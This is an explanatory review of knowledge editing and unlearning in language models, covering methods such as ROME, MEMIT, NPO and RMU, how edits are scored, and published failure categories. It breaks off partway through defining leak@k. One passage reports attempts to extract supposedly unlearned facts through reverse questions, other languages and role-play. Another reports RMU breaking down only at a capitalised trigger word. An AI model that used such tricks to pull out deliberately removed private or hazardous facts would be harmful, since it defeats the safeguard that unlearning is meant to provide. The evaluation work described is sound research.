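# Failure types in knowledge editing and unlearning, tested with open-ended questions

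## Editing, unlearning and testing with open questions

Knowledge editing means changing a language model so that it states a chosen new fact in place of an old one. Unlearning means changing a model so that it no longer reveals chosen facts. Developers want both because models go out of date and retraining one from scratch for every correction costs too much. Unlearning also has a legal motive. *Editing as Unlearning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites the "right to be forgotten" in European and Californian privacy law, which lets people request the deletion of their personal data.

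A language model generates an answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token. It stores facts in its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, of which there are often several billion. Because the model has no separate entry for "DNA" that an engineer could correct, editing methods have to act on weights, activations or prompts that affect many facts at once, which causes side effects.

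*KnowledgeSmith* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit meant to change a model's date for the discovery of the DNA double helix from the correct 1953 to a deliberately false 1955. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) had earlier introduced CounterFact, a test set of false facts. It uses false facts because an unedited model gives them a low probability, so if the model states one after an edit, the edit is the likely cause.

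### How the methods change a model

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (DNA double helix, discovered in, 1953). Meng and colleagues first looked for where a model retrieves the object. They garbled the subject's name in the input, restored the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer) one at a time, and recorded which restorations recovered the right answer. Restoring activations from feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, had a strong effect. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats a weight matrix in one such block as a lookup table from keys to values. To edit a fact, ROME computes a value that makes the model predict the new object, then adds a rank-one correction to the matrix so that the subject's key retrieves that value.

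MEMIT extends this approach to thousands of facts at once. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, give its objective as finding the weight change $\Delta$ that minimises

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2 .$$

Here $W$ is the old weight matrix, $K_1$ and $V_1$ hold the keys and values of the new facts, and $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold those of the facts to keep. Nobody can list everything a model has stored, so practitioners estimate $K_0$, typically from 100,000 triples drawn at random from Wikipedia. Improving the first term, the fit to the new facts, can worsen the second, the fit to the old ones. AlphaEdit drops the second term and projects the change onto the null space of $K_0$, the directions in which a change does not affect the output for those keys. This protects the model's other facts only to the extent that the sample represents them. The protection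 is also approximate, because in practice the projection keeps directions in which the sampled keys vary slightly.

An edit can also be made in the prompt. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) describes the usual form, in which a text asserting the new fact goes before the question and the weights stay unchanged. The weights still encode the old fact, so the result depends on whether the model follows the inserted text.

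Unlearning methods commonly start from a forget set of questions whose answers the model should lose and a retain set of questions whose answers it should keep. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by raising the model's prediction error on the forget set. *TOFU* (2024), a benchmark of invented author biographies, includes two common variants. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set. KL minimisation instead keeps the model's predictions on the retain set close to those of the original model, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

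Gradient ascent has no stopping point, because prediction error can grow without limit. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) replaced gradient ascent with a loss from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse response. Their method, NPO, uses only the worse response, which is the answer to forget. The updates to the model shrink once that answer is much less likely than it was under the starting model.

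At one chosen layer, RMU (representation misdirection unlearning) pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random direction and keeps those for retain-set text near their original values (*Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, 2026). *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) still counts RMU among the most widely used methods. In refusal training, developers pair each forget question with a reply such as "I don't know" and train the model to give that reply. *Replay What Matters* (2026) lists refusal training, gradient difference and NPO among current baselines.

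### A common formal statement

Luo and colleagues bring editing and unlearning under one pair of conditions. Let $p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ be the old model's probability distribution over answers to a question $x$, and $p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x)$ the changed model's. Let $Q^+$ be the questions whose answers should change and $Q^-$ those whose answers should stay. The change succeeds if

$$d\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x),\, q_{\text{target}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \eta_+ \quad \text{for every } x \in Q^+,$$

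$$d\big(p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x),\, p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in Q^- .$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between two distributions, $q_{\text{target}}$ is the distribution the developer wants, and $\eta_+$ and $\varepsilon$ are tolerances. Algorithms do not enforce these limits directly. In Luo and colleagues' formulation, they minimise a weighted sum of penalties for missing the target on $Q^+$, drifting on $Q^-$, and the overall size of the change. The two conditions also apply to a prompt edit if $p_{\theta'}$ stands for the old model with the inserted text.

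Editing and unlearning then differ only in $q_{\text{target}}$. For the question about the double helix, the editing target puts nearly all the probability on 1955, while the unlearning target is a neutral distribution that no longer favours 1953.

What counts as neutral is less settled. Zhang and colleagues' ideal is a model retrained without the forget set, which might still guess a date in the 1950s from other things it has read. Li and colleagues treat unlearning as an edit whose new answer is a refusal, arguing that a well-behaved assistant should admit ignorance of material it has never seen. On WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge, *Forget What Comes Next* sets the goal at random guessing, or 25% correct. A model can meet one of these standards and miss another. Li and colleagues also give the weakest standard, which requires only that the answer differ from the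 old one, so a refusal, the year 1847 and a line of nonsense would all pass.

Luo and colleagues' experiments make unlearning even more like editing. They included the updated fact in the retain set for their unlearning method, so the method also steers the model towards the new date. Their unlearning results therefore reflect replacing a fact more than simply removing it.

### Which answers should change

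The two question sets are too coarse for diagnosing failures. The DNA edit shows why it helps to sort questions into four scopes.

| Question | Scope | Old model | After the edit | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In which year did scientists discover the DNA double helix? | Target fact | 1953 | 1955 | No date, or a refusal |
| How many years lay between that discovery and the 1962 Nobel Prize for it? | Entailed fact | 9 | 7 | No figure that gives away 1953 |
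| In which year did scientists discover RNA? | Related independent fact | Its usual answer | The same answer | The same answer |
| What is the capital of Peru? | Unrelated fact | Lima | Lima | Lima |

An entailed fact is one that must change if the target fact changes. Here, the gap between the discovery and the prize changes from nine years (1962 minus 1953) to seven (1962 minus 1955). A model could also keep the gap at nine years by moving the prize to 1964, but the edit gives no reason to change the prize date. Entailed questions also matter for unlearning, because a model that refuses to date the discovery but answers "nine years" still reveals the date, which can be found by subtracting nine from 1962.

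The year for RNA is a related but independent fact. RNA is close in subject to DNA, but changing one date gives no reason to change the other. The capital of Peru is unrelated to the edit in both subject and logic. For both questions, the standard is the old model's answer, true or not, so if the model had the wrong year for RNA before the edit, giving the same wrong year afterwards counts as a success.

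Published definitions disagree about whether an edit should also change the facts that follow from it. The survey *A Dual-Axis Taxonomy of Knowledge Editing for LLMs* (Salehoof, Ramezani and colleagues, 2025) limits the scope of an edit to the original question and its paraphrases, and requires every other answer to stay the same. Read literally, this would make "seven years" an error. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the scope to any question whose answer logically depends on the changed fact. Luo and colleagues do much the same by including questions that need several steps of reasoning in $Q^+$. The wider definition suits the DNA edit better, because a model contradicts itself if it dates the discovery to 1955 but still counts nine years between the discovery and the prize.

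Luo and colleagues also include in $Q^+$ a question about the target fact in reverse, namely which molecule's structure scientists determined in a given year. ROME edits a fact in only one direction, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, so changing both directions takes two edits.

### Short-form measures

Most evaluations use short-answer questions and report some of the following four measures. Efficacy, which many papers call reliability, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit. Generalization is the same share for paraphrases of that question. Locality, or specificity, is the share of questions outside the edit's scope for which the edited model still gives the same answer as the original. Portability is the share of questions that the model answers correctly by reasoning from the new fact, such as the one about the Nobel Prize.

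The details behind these names vary, and they affect what a score means. On CounterFact, Meng and colleagues count an edit as effective if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. If the new answer is 1955 and the old one is 1953, a model that gives them probabilities of 2% and 1% would pass, though it would hardly ever say 1955. Locality scores depend on which questions are chosen. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the edit concerns Grete Stern's husband and the locality question concerns a clock tower in London. Because that question tests an unrelated fact, it could not catch damage to facts about similar people, where Meng and colleagues expect an edit to spill over.

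The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter. Luo and colleagues' item on the double helix offers 1953, 1955, 1954 and 1956, so a model that guesses at random will be right a quarter of the time. Scoring is quick and needs no judgement, which suits a benchmark with a million items.

Other tests have the model produce words but feed it the right ones along the way. This is teacher forcing: the tester scores each token of the answer while supplying the correct earlier tokens. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the prediction for token $j$ as

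$$\hat{y}_j = \arg\max_{v}\; p_\theta(v \mid x,\, y^*_{<j}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $v$ ranges over the model's vocabulary and $y^*_{<j}$ is the correct answer up to that point. In free generation the model's own earlier tokens $\hat{y}_{<j}$ take the place of $y^*_{<j}$, so that one wrong token can divert everything after it. Grete Stern's husband was Horacio Coppola. Under teacher forcing the model receives "Horacio" and has only to supply "Coppola", even if, left to itself, it would have begun with another man's name.

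The usual match ratio can also overstate accuracy on years, because it gives credit for each correct token. If the model's vocabulary splits the target 1955 into "195" and "5", a model that still answers 1953 scores 50%.

Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, because scoring ends where the correct answer ends. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) reports that the typical target is fewer than five tokens, so testers never see what the model would have written next. When Yang and colleagues let edited models generate text until they stopped naturally, scores fell steeply. One model, asked for the first Nobel laureate in physics, answered Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen and then repeated the name over and over. Another answered a question about April Fools' Day with "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", which a scorer who stops after the first two words would mark as correct.

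*KLOD* (2026) still uses teacher forcing for its main efficacy and generalization scores, and adds a free-generation check on 500 cases, but not for locality. Similarly, most editing methods give the model the correct earlier words of a passage during training. According to *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026), the surrounding text can make a fact look like a plausible continuation before the model has learned it.

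### What an open answer can show

Free generation refers to how a model produces its answer, while the openness of a question depends on how much the answer may contain. A model can freely generate the single token "Lima", but its answer to "Explain in two sentences how and when scientists discovered the structure of DNA" can be right or wrong in many more ways.

If the model picks the letter for 1955 in a multiple-choice test, the tester learns only that it preferred 1955 to three other years. In an open answer, the same model may write 1955 in the first sentence and 1953 in the second. It may give the new date but credit the discovery to a laboratory that never existed, or get every fact right but write five sentences when the prompt allowed two. After unlearning, a model could pick a wrong letter because the format doesn't let it refuse, because it invented a date, or because it is too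 damaged to write a sentence. The tester can tell these causes apart only by reading a written reply. Luo and colleagues sorted the failures they saw in open answers into six categories.

In an early demonstration, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL, a small model by present standards, to give the physicist Pierre Curie's field as medicine. They then had it continue sentences that did not ask for his field. After an edit with KE, a method in which a second network predicts the weight changes, the text broke down into "medicine medicine medicine". After an edit with ROME, the model carried the new fact over to these sentences but added another falsehood, writing that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine.

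They also had 15 volunteers compare texts from models edited with ROME and with a constrained form of fine-tuning (ordinary further training). The volunteers were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The automatic measures had not detected this loss of fluency. The comparison covered only 50 edits, so the ratios are rough.

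Open answers are harder to grade. Exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades or labels the answers. Graders also need a no-change control, in which the model answers the same prompts before it is changed. Without one, they can blame the edit for an error the model already made. In the Curie experiment, GPT-2 XL placed Robert Millikan, another physicist, in astronomy after the ROME edit, but the unedited model had already called him an astronomer.

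## Two published lists of failures and how they were made

Luo and colleagues drew their six categories from answers to open-ended questions, but most of their measurements come from multiple-choice tests, and they use some of the same names for both. Each category's meaning therefore depends partly on how they changed and tested the models.

### Luo and colleagues' experiments

They used 13 models from six families, with 1 billion to 123 billion weights. They edited with AlphaEdit and unlearned with ReLearn, which trains the model on replacement answers instead of only suppressing the old one. They also repeated the multiple-choice tests with gradient ascent for unlearning and MEND for editing. MEND uses a small trained network to turn a training signal into weight changes.

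The experiments cover biology, economics, history and physics. For each subject, GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, generated a knowledge graph, which is a network of concepts joined by named relations. The researchers then chose a fact from the graph and changed it, one fact at a time. Their published examples use one fact per subject:

- the discovery of the DNA double helix in 1953
- the Phillips curve as a relationship between inflation and unemployment
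- the signing of the Declaration of Independence in 1776
- the publication of general relativity in 1915

The number of training examples ranged from 1 to 10,000, but the extra examples are further questions about the same fact, which makes comparisons between subjects hard to interpret. Luo and colleagues found that history was harder to change than the other three subjects, but this could just be because 1776 is an unusually famous date.

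They sorted questions into three levels. "Root" questions covered the broad concept, such as what the double helix is. "Intermediate" questions covered its wider role, such as its influence on medical research, and "leaf" questions covered specific details or fields. Within each level, some questions asked for the fact directly, some asked for it in reverse or through several steps of reasoning, and others presented two conflicting claims ("Some sources claim 1952, others 1953. Which year is correct?").

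Luo and colleagues introduced open-ended answers at a later stage, which they call stress testing, and had GPT-4o judge them. To test for hallucination, they used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into repeating common falsehoods.

### The six categories

Luo and colleagues illustrate every category for every subject. The table gives their DNA example and one from another subject.

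| Category | Meaning | DNA example | Another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-forgetting | The old fact survives | The date stays 1953 after a change to 1955 | The Declaration keeps its 1776 date after a change to 1777 |
| Over-spreading | Related facts change too | The year for RNA changes | The year of the US Constitution changes |
| Conflict emergence | The model contradicts itself | The model gives both 1953 and 1955 | The Phillips curve links inflation with unemployment and also wages with productivity |
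| Knowledge drift | Performance falls on unrelated tasks | Errors appear about cell structure | Accuracy on quantum mechanics falls after a change to relativity |
| Instruction-following drop | The model follows complex instructions less well | The model fails to explain DNA replication in several steps | The model cannot solve multi-step relativity problems |
| Hallucination increase | The model invents more | The model invents a molecule, "X-DNA" | The model invents an economic "Y-Index" |

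Some of these examples would fit more than one category. An answer that dates the double helix to both 1953 and 1955 is a contradiction, but it is also under-forgetting because the old date has survived. Cell structure is a topic close to DNA, so an error about it could be over-spreading as easily as knowledge drift. The choice depends on where a grader draws the line between related and unrelated facts, and Luo and colleagues give no rule for this.

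The examples of lost instruction following fit their category least well. A model that cannot explain DNA replication may have lost the relevant biology, or may have become worse at reasoning. To show a loss of instruction following, the tester would need to set a requirement that the model could meet without that knowledge, such as a two-sentence limit.

The categories also differ in how many answers it takes to identify them. A single answer can contain a contradiction or an old date, but you can only find a "drop" or an "increase" by comparing many answers from before and after the change, so one invented molecule isn't enough to show that hallucination has increased.

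Under-forgetting is also ambiguous. Luo and colleagues' examples concern the target fact itself, but they measure under-forgetting by residual retention, which counts unchanged answers to related questions. A model could give the new date for the double helix every time and still have high residual retention.

### The failure table

Luo and colleagues summarise the six failures in a table of percentages. In the version here, the rows run from the highest editing percentage to the lowest, and an added last row gives the column totals.

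| Failure | Editing (%) | Unlearning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Over-spreading | 35 | 15 |
| Conflict emergence | 30 | 12 |
| Instruction-following drop | 22 | 18 |
| Under-forgetting | 20 | 35 |
| Knowledge drift | 18 | 10 |
| Hallucination increase | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 130 | 94 |

The table's caption labels these figures the "percentage of observed failures". If every failure had exactly one label, each column would add up to 100. The editing column adds up to 130, so either some answers have several labels or the rows use different denominators. The unlearning column adds up to 94, so if its figures are shares of all failures, at least 6% of the failures fit none of the six categories.

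The figures could instead be shares of all answers, including correct ones. Each row could also come from a different set of questions, with under-forgetting measured on the target fact and knowledge drift on unrelated facts. The column totals would then be meaningless. Luo and colleagues do not state the denominator, the number of answers, or which of the 13 models produced them. They name GPT-4o as the judge in the stress tests but do not say whether it also assigned the labels counted here.

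The missing total may be 100 answers per method, since that would produce whole percentages and the benchmark includes 100 sets of evaluation questions for each level of each subject. This is only a guess, because rounding produces whole percentages from any total. The total affects which differences could be due to chance. If each method had 100 independent answers, the differences in under-forgetting, over-spreading and contradiction would be larger than chance would usually produce. The differences in the other three categories, including a gap of one answer in hallucination, would be within the range that chance usually produces.

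The table is also hard to reconcile with the same authors' charts. It labels under-forgetting "RR", for residual retention, and lists it as 20% for editing and 35% for unlearning, but the chart of residual retention runs from about 72% to 82%. The table lists contradiction after unlearning as 12%, but the conflict-rate chart's axis starts at about 22%. The charts may differ because they come from multiple-choice tests, but if so, the same label stands for two different quantities.

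The ranking within each column is more useful than the exact figures. Editing most often caused over-spreading and contradiction, while unlearning most often left the old fact in place. This agrees with Luo and colleagues' conclusion from the multiple-choice experiments that editing tends to spread too far and unlearning not far enough. Their unlearning runs also trained the model towards a new fact, so the 35% figure may not apply to methods that only remove a fact.

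### Inconsistencies in the paper

Luo and colleagues give two accounts of where over-spreading is worst. Their introduction says that editing over-spreads "especially at higher nodes", meaning towards the root of the knowledge graph, but their results section says "especially in lower hierarchy levels". They also assign levels inconsistently, labelling the question of when scientists discovered the double helix as a leaf question in the overview diagram and a root question in the appendix. Neither account can guide the choice of test questions until the levels have a fixed definition.

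The paper is also inconsistent about which method does more harm. According to the introduction, unlearning better preserves "general task integrity", and the failure table supports this, with lower figures for unlearning in every category except under-forgetting. The appendix, however, describes unlearning as "inherently more disruptive than editing", based on an experiment that changed five facts one after another in three models. By the fifth change, accuracy on the first fact had fallen from 55.0% to 53.5% with editing and from 54.2% to 27.2% with unlearning.

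Both statements could be true if unlearning does little damage when done once but a lot when repeated. The fall to 27.2% is hard to interpret because "accuracy" could mean two things. If it means giving the replacement answer, the model lost an earlier update. The fall would be a success if it means giving the original answer, which the model was supposed to forget. Luo and colleagues treat the fall as damage, which fits their practice of training towards a new fact.

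More seriously, the editing and unlearning scores in the detailed accuracy tables are identical to two decimal places for three of the 13 models (Mistral-Small, Mistral-Large and Gemma-7B), in all 120 entries per model. Two methods this different would almost never produce this by chance, so one set of scores was probably copied from the other. Any comparison of editing with unlearning that averages over all 13 models includes these entries.

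### An earlier list based on paired articles

Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, had already proposed a list for longer texts. It covers editing only. They began with the existing short-form measures and looked for counterparts that would work on a whole article:

- **Edit consistency** is the degree to which the text treats the new fact as true. It corresponds to efficacy.
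- **Factual consistency** is the degree to which other facts that were true before the edit remain true in the text. It corresponds to locality.
- **Internal consistency** is the absence of contradictions within an article or between two articles. They relate it to portability.
- **Topicality** is whether each article stays on its subject.
- **Naturalness** is whether the text reads as if a person had written it.

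To apply these measures, they had the edited model write two articles in separate runs, one about the subject of the edit and one about something closely connected to it. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the subject article is about the tower and the related article is about the Champ de Mars, the park where it stands. Each prompt listed details to include, such as the city, the country and the architect. To find the related subject, they searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for the item with the most connections to both the edit's subject and the old answer.

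This design can reveal an edit that works in one text but fails in the next. A model might place the tower in Rome in the first article, then write in the second that the park is beside the tower in Paris. A short question about the tower's location would not reveal the contradiction.

Rosati and colleagues used 100 edits from CounterFact and 200 built from zSRE, a set of factual questions. This gave 600 articles for each combination of model and method. They also had unedited models write the same articles. A rating model, trained on ratings from GPT-4 and from people, scored each text from 1 to 7. The table shows the average scores for Llama-2-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023. IKE makes its edits through the prompt.

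| Measure | No edit | ROME | MEMIT | Fine-tuning | MEND | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit consistency, subject article | 2.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Edit consistency, related article | 2.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Factual consistency, subject article | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Factual consistency, related article | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 4.9 |
| Consistency between the articles | 6.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
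| Topicality | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Naturalness | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

ROME and MEMIT were best at getting the new fact into the subject article, but they also did the most damage to the other facts in it. Rosati and colleagues single out these two methods for this damage, although fine-tuning scored almost as low on this model, at 2.1. The unedited model scored only 3.5, so many of the old facts were wrong or missing before any edit. On CounterFact, only 18% of the edits to this model replaced a fact it had already learned, and the rest added a new one.

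Part of the fall in factual consistency may come from changes that the edit requires. An edit that moves a tower to Rome also puts it in Italy, but under the instructions for human raters, saying so counts as a failure to preserve the old fact that the tower is in France. Under the same instructions, moving the Champ de Mars to Rome raises a related article's score for edit consistency and lowers its score for factual consistency.

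A smaller test with human raters shows that this cannot explain the whole fall. For 12 edits, the researchers compared articles from an unedited model and a ROME-edited model with articles they wrote themselves as if the edit were true. Their own articles had to reflect the same consequences of the edit, but the raters still scored them higher for factual consistency than the ROME-edited model's articles. The raters also preferred the unedited model's articles to the ROME-edited model's on almost every measure except edit consistency and topicality.

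### Comparison with short-form scores

The long-form scores had little connection with the short-form ones. Rosati and colleagues measured this with rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the results in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. Edit consistency had correlations of 0.10 to 0.17 with the four short-form measures, while factual and internal consistency had correlations between −0.08 and 0.05.

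The two kinds of test gave very different results for ROME edits on CounterFact. Llama-2-chat scored 94% on short-form locality, which suggests that its other knowledge was almost intact, but its factual consistency in the subject articles was 1.4, against 4.0 without an edit. This is probably because locality questions are about other subjects, while the articles require many facts about the edited one.

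Noise in the ratings could also push the correlations toward zero. This matters most for internal consistency, where the human raters barely agreed with one another. The evidence is stronger for factual consistency because the gap between edited and unedited models is large.

### Failures in the lowest-rated articles

Rosati and colleagues also read 200 of the CounterFact outputs to see what had gone wrong. They took the 20 lowest-rated outputs for each of five methods on each of two models, Llama-2-chat and the older GPT-J. Because they chose only the lowest-rated outputs, the sample shows which failures can occur but not how common they are.

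Several articles did not stay on their subject. After a MEMIT edit made the French writer Paul Guimard Russian, the model described a Russian-born cosplayer of the same name, born in 1985. The related article still described the French writer, so the edit had in effect created a second person. In another text, the name "Delon" became "Deloy" and then "Deloyg". One article began with Milan as the capital of Japan, then described the government of Tokyo.

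Other articles contradicted themselves or each other. One attributed the iPod to Nintendo and, in the next sentence, to Apple. In a pair of articles, one called the writer Benoîte Groult a cousin of Guimard and the other called her his wife. The researchers counted this as a contradiction, although both could be true.

Some edits changed far more than they should have. An edit that gave the French actress Jeanne Moreau a Polish birthplace also made her teacher Polish. When fine-tuning changed the metal band Barren Earth's location to Sydney, the model also changed the band's members and subgenre. Some outputs also had obvious language errors, such as missing spaces between words and a biography of the British politician Tony Benn that named his parents as "Boston and Boston".

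### How the two lists compare

The next table pairs items from the two lists that describe the same failure. A low score on one of Rosati and colleagues' measures indicates that failure.

| What goes wrong | Luo and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The old answer survives | Under-forgetting | Edit consistency |
| Related facts change without reason | Over-spreading | Factual consistency |
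| Consequences of the new fact are missing | No separate category | Partly edit consistency in the related article |
| Unrelated facts get worse | Knowledge drift | Not measured |
| Statements contradict each other | Conflict emergence | Internal consistency |
| The model invents things | Hallucination increase | No separate measure |
| The model ignores instructions | Instruction-following drop | Topicality, in part |
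| The text loses its subject | No category | Topicality |
| The text is unreadable | No category | Naturalness |

Luo and colleagues' list has no label that fits the Benn biography or the name that kept changing. A grader limited to their six labels would have to call such damaged text a hallucination or a failure to follow instructions, which would inflate the counts for those two labels. This matters especially for unlearning, because gradient ascent can change a model so much that it no longer writes sentences.

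Rosati and colleagues' list has the opposite weakness, because both of their articles stay close to the edit and would not reveal a model that had forgotten the capital of Peru. The list also has no measure for invented details that contradict none of the known facts. One article about an office tower described a lucky white cat with a moving tail on the second floor. The factual consistency measure would miss the cat unless the known facts mentioned the building's animals. Every prompt also listed details to include, but no survey question covered whether the article had included them.

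The word "drift" has a different meaning in each list. Luo and colleagues' knowledge drift concerns unrelated tasks. Rosati and colleagues use "factual drift" for contradictions of known facts about the edited subject or its close relation, which is closer to what Luo and colleagues call over-spreading. They also use "topic drift" and "entity drift" for text that strays from its subject, which can happen without any change to a stored fact. If an edit to the date of the double helix also changed the date for RNA, Rosati and colleagues would count the error as factual drift, but Luo and colleagues would not count it as knowledge drift.

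## Under-forgetting, or the survival of the old answer

A changed model under-forgets if someone can still get the old target fact out of it. After an edit, this means the model still gives the old answer, such as 1953 for the double helix. If it answers 1957, the edit has failed, but that answer is not a case of under-forgetting.

Unlearning needs a wider definition of survival because there is no new answer to look for. The fact survives if any reasonable question brings it out, including a paraphrase or a question about the gap between the discovery and the Nobel Prize. The result depends heavily on how many questions a tester asks and what kind they are.

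### Cases that only look like survival or forgetting

A model may fail to give a fact because it never knew it, so measuring how much knowledge survives unlearning requires a no-change control, the same model tested before unlearning. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces SUITE, a benchmark built from real events, which includes the illness of Steve Jobs as a topic. Before unlearning, a small Llama model could give only 52% of the facts on this topic when asked directly or indirectly. After unlearning with PDU, a method that treats forgetting as a constrained optimisation problem, it gave 16%. If the model already knew all the facts it still gave, nearly a third of what it knew had survived.

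The question may also supply the fact being tested. If a tester asks which molecule's double-helix structure scientists discovered in 1953, an answer of "DNA" doesn't show that the model remembers the date, because it can answer from the words "double helix" alone.

A correct guess is harder to rule out. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, give an example based on a BBC article about a Polish bus route to the town of Hel changing its number from 666 to 669. They sampled 64 answers from a model trained without the article, and at least one was 669, which isn't surprising because the two numbers differ by a single digit. A no-change control would not help, because the unchanged model was trained on the article. The tester needs a model that was never trained on the fact. Researchers can train one for invented authors or recent news, but not for something as widely reported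 as the Challenger disaster.

### Asking for the same fact in different ways

SUITE covers the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's illness and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For each topic, Peleg and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro extract 25 atomic facts (facts small enough to test one at a time), then checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. They ask for each fact in three ways:

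- **Direct** questions name the topic and ask for the fact, such as how many seconds after liftoff Challenger broke apart.
- **Reverse** questions state the fact and ask for the topic, such as which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.
- **Indirect** questions leave out the name and require a step of reasoning, such as how far into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened.

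Each question has 15 variants, ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the variants for training and Gemini 3 Pro wrote those for testing, so a method gains nothing by learning one writing style. Indirect questions appear only in the test. The researchers ask every question on its own and again after three questions about facts the model should keep, because answering those encourages it to answer the next one too. An LLM judge reads the replies, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no reply reveals it.

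Peleg and colleagues also trained models on a forget set of only direct questions, modeled on an earlier benchmark, to find out what a narrower test would miss. The table shows the percentage of Challenger facts that a 3-billion-parameter Llama model still revealed. There are 25 facts, so each one counts for four percentage points. JensUn trains the model to answer "No idea", and JensUn++, the researchers' extension of it, trains a full-sentence refusal.

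| Method | Direct | Direct and indirect | Reverse | All questions | All questions, trained on SUITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 92 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient difference | 0 | 12 | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| JensUn | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| NPO | 16 | 28 | 92 | 96 | 12 |
| PDU | 12 | 24 | 92 | 92 | 36 |
| RMU | 4 | 80 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JensUn++ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

RMU seems to have removed all but one fact when tested with direct questions alone, but testing with all the questions shows that it removed none. The share of facts that survive likewise rises from 16% to 96% for NPO and from 12% to 92% for PDU.

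These jumps have different causes. For NPO and PDU, indirect questions add only 12 points, and nearly all the rest comes from reverse questions, which the narrow training data did not include. A correct answer to a reverse question is also weaker evidence that a fact survives. The United States lost two space shuttles, and only Challenger broke up during launch, so a model could name it without retaining the 73-second figure. The 92% therefore shows that these models still connect Challenger with the disaster, not that they retain 92% of the separate facts.

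RMU's result is harder to excuse, because indirect questions ask for the fact itself and raised its figure from 4% to 80%. A side test by Peleg and colleagues suggests why. They asked the RMU model ten harmless questions containing the word "Challenger", such as one about the Dodge car, and it produced nonsense every time. When they wrote the word in lowercase, it gave readable answers. RMU had apparently learned to break down only at the capitalized word, so a question that avoided it didn't trigger the breakdown. This doesn't explain why RMU still revealed every fact after training on SUITE, which included reverse questions without the name.

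Better training data helped every other method. The last column may overstate how well they work, though, because Peleg and colleagues chose each method's settings on the Challenger topic. Their test that unlearned all four topics one after another is fairer. There, NPO revealed 80% of the Salem facts, mostly through reverse questions, and 29% across the four topics. JensUn++ revealed 3%.

The researchers also tried questions in French and Spanish, role-play and other tricks for getting round a model's training. In the same four-topic test, these raised the totals by at most two points. Ordinary questions had already drawn out most of the surviving facts.

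### Worst case or average

SUITE scores forgetting by the worst case, so one revealing answer outweighs any number of safe ones. This makes sense for a private address or a dangerous recipe, where a single disclosure does the harm. For an edit that corrects a date, an average is more useful, because the developer will mainly want to know how often users get the old date.

The worst case also depends on how many times the tester asks. Three types of question, 15 variants and two contexts give about 90 answers per fact. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of being judged correct by luck or by mistake, about 60% of completely forgotten facts would still count as known, because $1 - 0.99^{90} \approx 0.60$. The real error rate must be much lower for refusals, since JensUn++ scored zero. But a method that replaces the old answer with other guesses is more likely to hit the right one by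 chance than a method that refuses, so the criterion favours refusal.

A worst-case figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts, and two figures based on different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. Peleg and colleagues use average scores for the facts a model should keep, so their forgetting and retention percentages aren't comparable either.

### Repeated sampling

Even a single question can give different results if the tester asks it more than once. Many evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable next token and so gives the same answer every time. Deployed chatbots usually sample from the probabilities instead. If each sampled answer has a probability $p$ of revealing the fact, and the samples are independent, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers reveals it is

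$$1-(1-p)^k .$$

If a model reveals the old answer in 5% of its responses ($p = 0.05$), the probability that it does so at least once in 20 independent responses ($k = 20$) is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$.

Reisizadeh and colleagues turned this idea into a measure called leak@$k$. They score each answer from 0 to 1 for how much it reveals, and define the measure as the expected highest score among $k$ answers:

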